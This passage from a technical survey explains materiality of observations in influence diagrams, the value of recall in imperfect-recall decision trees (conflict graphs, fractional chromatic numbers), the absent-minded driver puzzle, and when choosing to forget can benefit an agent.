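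Without the coin, no code can beat 10.95. There are eight equally likely combinations of coin and cards, and each occurs with a correct display about 12.4% of the time. Losing a single point in one of these cases would lower the average by about 0.124, more than the 0.05 lost by the policy in the second row. The best policy therefore gets full points whenever the display is correct. This requires the second player to follow the display and the signal to identify the card in the coin's envelope. When the display is wrong, the second player then knows nothing about the card in the envelope the display shows, so the loss of 0.05 is unavoidable.

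Seeing the coin is therefore worth 10.99 − 10.95 = 0.04 to the second player. If the display is wrong 2% of the time, seeing the coin is worth 0.08, and if the display is always right, seeing the coin is worth nothing. The value also depends on the difference between the two payoffs. If a correct card earned only 2 points, following a wrong display would be as good as following the coin, and seeing the coin would again be worth nothing.

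Deleting the arrow D → W, which the noisy game doesn't use, gives a diagram that Lemma 26 does not cover, because the order W, U, Z, D, D′ now satisfies all three conditions. Theorem 2 still doesn't allow the coin to be deleted, because the players would have to agree on a best value of Z for each reading of the display, and the first player doesn't see the display. In the noisy game, the coin is still worth 0.04 to the second player. A completeness proof must therefore also cover diagrams that meet all three conditions and fail only the final check.

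### Two messengers

Noise can hide the coin only in a chance event, because the model fixes the probabilities of chance events, while the agent chooses the rules for decisions. Carey illustrates the difficulty by adding two more decisions, D₂ and D₃, to the diagram.

In the game, these are two messengers who are supposed to pass the display's reading on to the outcome. The first messenger sees the display, the second hears what the first says, and both also see the coin. The second player hears both messengers. The bonus point now depends on whether the named envelope's number matches what the first messenger says, and a correct card still earns 10 points.

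The messengers can smuggle the coin to the second player. Suppose the first messenger does the job as intended and passes on W, while the second says W ⊕ Z. The second player combines the two messages:

W ⊕ (W ⊕ Z) = Z.

For example, if the display shows 1 and the coin is 0, both messengers say 1, and the second player works out that the coin is 0. The second player can then name the matching envelope without seeing the coin, and the team earns 10.99. Carey calls this superimposition, because the coin's value is laid over a message that already has another purpose.

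The team can do better if the first messenger ignores the display and says Z. The second messenger then says Z ⊕ Z, which is always 0, and the second player again recovers the coin from the two messages. The card earns 10 points and the named envelope always matches what the first messenger said, so the team earns 11, the highest possible total. Since the second player doesn't need to see the coin, the value of seeing it in this model is zero.

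The formulas in the thesis contain a slip. They give the first messenger's rule as Z ⊕ Z and compare the envelope with that messenger's number. The first messenger would always say 0, and the team would earn only 10.5. Carey's total of 11 is correct if the first messenger says Z, or if the formulas compare the envelope with the second messenger's number instead.

This code defeats one model, but a different model with the same arrows can still make Z material. In this model, a chart replaces the coin. The chart colours four of the numbers from 1 to 8 red and the other four blue, and all 70 such charts are equally likely. The hidden cards become a secret colour, red or blue, and a secret suit, one of four. The first player sees the chart and both secrets and chooses a number, and the display shows that number's colour. Each messenger can say only "red" or "blue". The team earns a point if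 the first messenger names the secret colour and another if the second player names the secret suit.

If the second player sees the chart, the team always earns 2. The first player chooses the number that has the secret colour and whose position among the four numbers of that colour indicates the suit. The first messenger repeats the colour on the display, and the second player looks up the number on the chart.

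Now suppose the second player can't see the chart, and consider only the cases where the secret colour is red. To earn 2 points every time, the first messenger must say "red" in all of them. This messenger knows only the chart and the display, so for each chart the display must show one colour when the secret is red and the other when it is blue. This leaves the first player only four numbers to choose from, and each suit needs a different one.

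Besides the number, the second player has two clues that can vary with the chart: the display's colour and the second messenger's word. For each of the four combinations of these clues, the second player needs a fixed list that assigns a suit to each of the eight numbers. A list works for a chart only if the four numbers available to the first player have four different suits. At most 2⁴ = 16 sets of four numbers meet this condition, and a list reaches that maximum when it assigns each suit to two numbers. Four lists can therefore work for at most 64 of the 70 charts. The team sometimes loses a point, so the chart is material for the second player.

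The messengers can still pass on some information about Z, but not enough. Theorem 8's proof also relies on giving Z more values than the other observations can convey. But the chart game settles only this arrangement of arrows, and a completeness proof would need a method that works for every diagram.

### Complete or not

A proof that Theorem 2 is complete would start with an arrow that the theorem cannot delete under any choice of sets, order and fixed hidden variables. It would then have to construct a model in which the agent does worse without that arrow. The construction would have to block every code that the other decisions could use, including codes that nobody intended when assigning them their tasks. Lemma 26 supplies some of the paths for such a model, but it covers only one choice of sets and fixes no hidden variables.

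Some diagrams may also make an observation worthless in every model for a reason that Theorem 2 does not capture. The matching game exposed such a gap in the older deletion procedure.

A counterexample to Theorem 2 would need only one diagram. For a small diagram, a computer could try every choice of sets and every order and confirm that none deletes the arrow. It would be harder to prove that, in every model of the diagram, any optimal policy can be turned into an equally good one that doesn't use the observation. Smuggling alone could not prove this, because in some models the other decisions have too few options to carry the message. The replacement policy has to work however many options they have, as it does when two guards agree to act as if a coin had landed heads.

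The evidence so far does not favour a counterexample. In the games above, each observation that the theorems leave undecided can be made material by choosing a suitable model. But these are small diagrams, and Carey concludes that a complete criterion for insoluble problems will need new insights. Carey and colleagues left the question open in 2024, and nobody appears to have published a proof or a counterexample since.

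## 2024 to 2026: how much memory can be worth in decision trees

Game theorists study forgetting with decision trees, the older diagrams that influence diagrams were designed to replace. They mostly ask how much an agent can lose by forgetting, rather than whether a particular memory can matter. Part of the interest comes from AI. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons to build AI agents that forget. For example, a poker program that forgets unimportant details of earlier play can model the present in more detail, and privacy rules may stop a driving assistant from storing information about the driver whose skill it has to judge.

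### Positions that look the same

Each path through a decision tree leads to an end point with its own payoff. Decision points that the agent cannot tell apart form an information set, and the agent must follow the same rule at all of them. The agent has forgotten something if its earlier observations or choices would distinguish points in the same information set.

One example is the agent that puts a handkerchief in its left or right pocket to record a coin toss and later guesses how the coin landed. Its tree has eight end points, one for each combination of coin, pocket and guess. The agent sees the coin before choosing a pocket, so the two points at which it may make that choice are in separate information sets. The four points at which it may have to guess form a single information set if it has forgotten both the coin and the pocket, and four separate sets if it remembers both.

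Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, define the value of recall as a ratio:

*best expected payoff with full memory ÷ best expected payoff without it.*

For the agent with the handkerchief, this ratio is 1 / 0.5 = 2. Payoffs must not be negative, and adding a constant to all of them changes the ratio. If the agent also received 1 for taking part, it would earn 2 with memory and 1.5 without, and the ratio would fall to 4/3. The value of information, which is a difference, would still be 0.5. But the ratio is above 1 exactly when the difference is above zero.

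Full memory restores what the agent once knew or did, but doesn't add anything it never observed. In one of the paper's examples, an agent earns 2/3 without memory, 3/2 with it, and 2 if it also learns the result of a chance event it never observed. The value of recall is the ratio of the payoffs with and without memory, so it is 9/4 here. The ratio would be 3 if it included the gain from learning the chance event. Berker and colleagues warn that the distinction between forgotten and unobserved information can become blurred. If we add a point where the agent sees a hidden coin but has only one available action, the coin changes from unobserved to forgotten while the problem otherwise stays the same.

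### Limits on the ratio

If a tree has no chance events and no path passes through the same information set twice, the value of recall is 1, because the agent can pick the best end point in advance and choose a policy that leads there. This is why memory adds nothing in the matching game, where the agent only has to make the same choice twice.

For trees with chance events in which no path passes through the same information set twice, Berker and colleagues give an upper limit on the value of recall that depends only on how the chance events branch. Each chance event gets a number, starting from the bottom of the tree. The number is the sum of the values of the event's branches, where a branch counts as 1 if no chance events lie below it, and otherwise as the largest number below it. The limit is the largest number in the tree. A single coin toss has the number 2, so memory can be worth at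 most a factor of 2 to the agent with the handkerchief, whatever the payoffs. If a six-sided die were rolled whenever the coin landed heads, the limit would be 6 + 1 = 7.

Some trees reach the limit. Suppose a chance event has n equally likely results and the agent must repeat the result twice to earn 1, but forgets everything after the first time. It earns 1/n on average, and would earn 1 if it remembered, so the ratio is n. In other trees the limit is far too high because it doesn't depend on the information sets. For example, if the agent already remembers everything, the ratio is 1 however many chance events there are.

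These results concern the best attainable payoff. Memory can lower the payoff of an agent that improves one rule at a time, because the agent can get stuck. Suppose an agent goes left or right twice. It earns 1 for left then left, 0.01 for right then left, and 0 if it ends by going right. Without memory, going left at the second step is always better, and going left at the first step is then better too. With memory, the agent can get stuck with a policy of going right first, then left after a right but right after a left. This policy earns 0.01, and no change to a single rule improves on it.

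Berker and colleagues also prove that the value of recall is NP-hard to compute for given payoffs, so no known method is fast on every large tree. It is also NP-hard for a designer who can restore only a few memories to choose the best ones, even if the designer can instantly look up the best attainable payoff of any tree.

### Conflict graphs

In October 2026, Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *What You Earn from What You Learn*, replaced the upper limit with an exact answer for trees in which no path visits an information set twice. They keep the tree and its information sets fixed and look for the largest ratio that any payoffs can produce. The answer comes from a family of graphs, which have nothing to do with influence diagrams. To draw one of them:

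1. Give the agent full memory and choose a deterministic policy for it.
2. Draw a dot for every end point that this policy can reach.
3. Join two dots if their paths pass through the same information set of the *forgetful* agent and make different choices there.

The result is a conflict graph. If two end points are joined, no deterministic policy of the forgetful agent can reach both, because it would have to make two different choices in the same information set. One policy can reach every end point in a group if no two of them are joined, because their paths then make the same choice in every information set they share.

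The graph's fractional chromatic number gives the size of the conflict. Suppose each dot must be switched on for one hour in total, and joined dots may never be on at the same time. The fractional chromatic number is the length in hours of the shortest possible schedule. The ordinary chromatic number is the fewest colours that give joined dots different colours. It is the length of the shortest schedule if each dot's hour must be a single unbroken slot, shared by all dots of its colour. Equivalently, the fractional chromatic number is the largest total weight the dots can have when no weight is negative and no group of dots, no two of which are joined, weighs more than 1.

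Berker and colleagues prove the following:

*The largest ratio over all payoffs equals the largest fractional chromatic number of any conflict graph, over all deterministic policies of the agent with full memory.*

Each definition gives one half of the proof. The first half sets the payoff at each weighted end point to its weight divided by the probability of the chance results on its path, and all other payoffs to zero. The agent with full memory then has an expected payoff equal to the total weight. The forgetful agent can collect only the weight of a group of unjoined dots, which is at most 1, so the ratio is at least the total weight.

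For the second half, suppose the shortest schedule takes c hours. The forgetful agent picks a random moment in the schedule and follows a policy that reaches every end point on duty at that moment. Each end point is on duty for one hour out of c, so on average the agent earns at least 1/c of what it would with full memory, whatever the payoffs. At least one of the deterministic policies it picks from does as well as this average, so the ratio is at most c.

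With the handkerchief, suppose the policy with full memory guesses whatever the coin showed. It reaches two end points, one after heads and one after tails. Both paths pass through the forgetful agent's single information set for guessing, but the guess is heads on one path and tails on the other. The conflict graph is therefore two dots joined by a line. The two end points can't be on duty together, so the schedule takes two hours and the ratio is 2. Every other policy also reaches only two end points, so none gives a higher ratio.

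The ratio can also be 2 with a biased coin. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time and the payoff for a correct guess is 1/0.9 after heads and 10 after tails, the agent earns 2 on average with memory and 1 without. In general, changing the probabilities does not affect the largest possible ratio as long as every result remains possible, because different payoffs can offset the change.

### Five flower beds

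The ratio need not be a whole number. Berker and colleagues illustrate this with a tree whose conflict graph is a ring of five dots. The tree works like a problem in which five flower beds form a circle and each pair of neighbouring beds shares a tap that can point at either one. Each morning a gardener learns which bed needs water, with all five equally likely, and then sets the two taps beside it. The gardener earns 1 if both taps point at the right bed and 0 otherwise. On reaching each tap, the gardener recognises it but has forgotten which bed needs water and what happened at any earlier tap.

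A gardener with full memory always earns 1. Without memory, a deterministic policy gives each tap a fixed direction. Neighbouring beds share a tap, so the policy can't work for both. Any three of the five beds include two neighbours, so the best policy works for only two beds and earns 2/5. The gardener therefore earns 5/2 times as much with full memory.

The conflict graph joins each bed to its two neighbours. Beds 1 and 3 can be on duty for the first half hour, followed by 2 and 4, 3 and 5, 4 and 1, and 5 and 2 for half an hour each. This schedule gives every bed its hour and takes two and a half hours. No schedule is shorter, since at most two beds can be on duty at once. An ordinary colouring of the ring needs three colours. Berker and colleagues show that the same construction, with one shared decision for every line, turns any graph into a tree whose value of recall is that graph's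 fractional chromatic number.

### Checking pairs of end points

The theorem implies that the largest ratio is either 1 or at least 2. If no conflict graph has a line, all the dots can be on duty together and every schedule takes one hour. A single line requires at least two hours, because the dots at its ends have to take turns. For particular payoffs, the ratio can lie between 1 and 2. In the relay game, for example, seeing the coin raised the team's total from 1.75 to 2, a factor of 8/7.

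We can therefore find out whether memory could ever help by checking the end points two at a time. Memory can help exactly when there are two end points such that a single policy with full memory can reach both, depending on chance, but no single deterministic policy without it can. To check a pair, we compare the choices on the two paths. Memory can help if the choices match at every information set the paths share under full memory, but differ at one or more that they share without it. A tree with 1,000 end points has 499,500 pairs, which a computer can check quickly.

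In the tree with the handkerchief, the end points "heads, left pocket, guess heads" and "tails, right pocket, guess tails" form such a pair. The matching game has no such pair because any two of its end points differ in the first choice, or in the second choice after the same first one, so even an agent with full memory has to pick between them. In any such pair, the two paths must separate at a chance event, since a deterministic policy never takes two different branches at the same decision point.

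Computing the largest ratio exactly is much harder than checking whether it is above 1. Berker and colleagues compare two versions of the problem, which both ask whether the ratio reaches a given threshold. One is about the value of perfect information to an agent that forgets nothing but has not observed everything. For example, a buyer who can't tell a good used car from a bad one can gain at most a factor of 2 from an inspection. In this version, the largest ratio is always a whole number, equal to the size of the largest group of dots that are all joined to one another. A policy and such a group are enough to prove that the ratio reaches the threshold, and both are quick to check. The problem is NP-complete, which means that it is among the hardest problems for which a proof of a "yes" answer can be checked quickly.

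The other version, about the value of recall, is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Solving a problem in the class Σ₂ᵖ means deciding whether *some* x works against *every* y. Here x is a policy with full memory together with a set of payoffs, and y is a policy of the forgetful agent. Even once x is given, there may be too many forgetful policies to check one by one. Berker and colleagues conclude that solvers that often work well on NP problems in practice cannot be used in the same way for the value of recall. They used GPT 5.5 Pro to develop some of the proofs, and the model produced the construction that led to the NP-completeness result.

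### What a tree fixes and a diagram leaves open

The pairwise check applies to a decision tree, which fixes the possible results of each chance event, their probabilities and the available choices, so that only the payoffs vary. A graphical criterion for influence diagrams has to cover models with any number of results and choices, so the pairwise check does not provide the complete test that is still missing for them.

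The theorem covers any extra information, so we can apply it to the memory of the pocket alone. The ratio is 1 if the agent has only one pocket, because the handkerchief then can't record anything, and 2 if the agent has two pockets. Both trees fit the same diagram, so a ratio of 1 in one of them does not show that the memory is worthless in every model of that diagram.

A high ratio can also mislead, because every end point in a tree has its own payoff, whereas a diagram restricts what the outcome may depend on. If we delete the arrow from the coin to the outcome, the outcome depends only on the guess, and remembering the pocket is immaterial in every model. The largest ratio is still 2, because the tree has not changed and the theorem also covers payoffs that reward the agent for naming the coin.

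A ratio of 1 rules out materiality in all models with the same possible values, because the theorem covers every payoff that the diagram allows and many more. But checking larger and larger trees cannot rule out materiality for the diagram as a whole without a limit on how many values a model might need.

### The absent-minded driver

Some trees have no counterpart among ordinary influence diagrams. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) describe a driver planning the journey home from a bar. The first exit from the highway leads to a dangerous area, with a payoff of 0. The second leads home, with a payoff of 4. A driver who misses both spends the night at a motel, with a payoff of 1. The two exits look the same, and a driver who reaches the second will not remember passing the first.

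With full memory, the driver continues at the first exit, leaves at the second and earns 4. Without it, there are only two deterministic policies. Always exiting earns 0 and always continuing earns 1. But suppose the driver exits with probability e each time. The expected payoff is then

4 · (1 − e) · e + 1 · (1 − e)² = 1 + 2e − 3e².

This is largest at e = 1/3, where it equals 4/3. The driver has to randomise afresh at each exit, because tossing a coin in the bar and sticking to the result would only give an average of 0 and 1.

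Lee and Bareinboim prove that an influence diagram always has a deterministic optimal policy by changing the rule for one decision while keeping the other rules the same. The driver can't do that, because any change to the rule applies at both exits. Piccione and Rubinstein say a tree has "absentmindedness" if a path can pass through the same information set twice, and they prove that randomising can beat every deterministic policy only in such trees. Finding the best policy then means maximising a polynomial in the choice probabilities, like the one above. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) describes a strong equivalence between the two problems.

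The driver's value of recall is 4 / (4/3) = 3, even though the tree has no chance events. With other payoffs it can be as high as 4. If the motel is worth 0, the driver's best strategy is to exit half the time, which leads home with probability 1/4 and earns 1. The value of recall can be much higher on longer journeys. In an example from Berker and colleagues, an agent has to go left n/2 times and then right n/2 times, and its memory is erased after every step. Its best strategy is to choose at random, which succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ. For ten steps, memory increases the chance of success by a factor of 1,024.

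An influence diagram with one node per decision cannot represent the driver's problem. If each exit has its own node, each also has its own rule, so the driver can plan to continue at D₁ and exit at D₂, which earns 4 without any memory. If a single node stands for both exits, the driver must do the same thing at both and can't earn more than 1.

Researchers have extended the diagrams in two ways. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021) uses one decision node for the rule and adds a chance node for each occasion on which the agent applies it. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) keeps a decision node for each exit but gives both the same policy node. Each arrow out of the policy node stands for a separate random draw from the same rule. The graphical criteria for materiality assume that every decision has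 its own policy node, so they do not cover diagrams in which decisions share one.

### Second thoughts at the exit

Piccione and Rubinstein were mainly interested in a puzzle about what the driver should think on reaching an exit. Suppose the driver can't randomise and has planned to continue. On reaching an exit, the driver considers it equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving now seems to be worth 4/2 = 2, more than the 1 that the plan earns. The driver therefore wants to abandon the plan, despite having learned nothing unexpected.

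Randomising doesn't remove the puzzle. A driver who exits with probability 1/3 always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three, so at any exit the probability of being at the first is 3/5. If the driver then chooses a new rule for that exit and any later one, 1/3 no longer seems best. The only rule the driver wouldn't want to change in this way is to exit with probability 5/9, but its expected payoff, calculated at the bar, is only 32/27, or about 1.19.

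The conflict disappears if the driver reconsiders only the current choice and assumes that any later choice will follow the original rule. Exiting is then worth

(3/5) · 0 + (2/5) · 4 = 8/5,

and continuing is worth

(3/5) · (4 · 1/3 + 1 · 2/3) + (2/5) · 1 = 8/5.

The driver has no reason to depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein found both ways of reasoning appealing and did not choose between them. A published reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver*, argues that the considerations in the bar and on the road differ but there is no paradox. The value of recall does not depend on who is right, because it is measured by comparing the best plans made in advance.

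### When it pays to forget

Remembering can't hurt a lone agent that plans optimally, but it can hurt an agent when someone else responds to what that agent is likely to do. Berker and colleagues give the example of Alice, who is deciding whether to trust an investment bot called Bobble. If she does, Bobble first goes through a free trial and then handles her money. It can cooperate or defect at each stage. Defecting in the trial ends the game and earns Bobble nothing. If Bobble cooperates twice, it earns 2 and Alice earns 1. If it cooperates in the trial and then takes the money, it earns 3 and Alice earns 0.

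Suppose Bobble can't remember whether the trial is over. If it cooperates with probability p each time, it earns

2p² + 3p(1 − p) = 3p − p²,

which is largest when p = 1. It therefore always cooperates, and Alice can trust it. With full memory, Bobble would cooperate in the trial and then take the money. Alice foresees this and walks away with a tiny payoff, say 0.01, and Bobble gets 0. Memory has made both of them worse off. Bobble could still behave as if it had no memory, but Alice has no reason to believe that it would.

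If forgetting can be an advantage, an agent may want to choose what to forget. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) study this with an imaginary pill that erases chosen memories. The other players see the agent take the pill, so they know it has forgotten. For software, Schlegel and Sun suggest using trusted execution environments, secure areas of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program is running. A program running in one could show that it deletes what it has learned.

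One of their examples, which they credit to Wei Dai, is a shopkeeper who sells to the same customer on two days. The most that the customer would pay is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and is the same on both days. If the shopkeeper remembers the first day, a purchase reveals that the customer values the product highly, and the price goes up. The customer anticipates this and is reluctant to buy. In equilibrium, the first price is 0.3, but only customers who would pay at least 0.6 accept it. They face a price of 0.6 on the second day, while everyone else is offered 0.3 again. The shopkeeper earns

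0.4 · (0.3 + 0.6) + 0.3 · 0.3 = 0.45

on average. (The formula in the paper swaps the probabilities 0.4 and 0.3, but its total is correct.) A shopkeeper who forgets the customer overnight charges 0.5 on both days. Half of all customers buy twice, so the average is 0.5.

Choosing to forget can also help people trade information. A buyer wants to inspect a secret before paying for it, but has no need to pay after seeing it. If the buyer can agree to forget the secret unless they buy it, the seller can safely let them inspect it.

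Sometimes forgetting helps only if a whole group does it. Schlegel and Sun describe a gang that extorts a different business each day and punishes low offers to frighten future victims. If only one owner forgets the gang's past, that owner gains nothing, because the gang still wants to frighten the others. If all the owners publicly forget, punishing one of them no longer affects what the next one offers, and the gang does better by accepting low offers.
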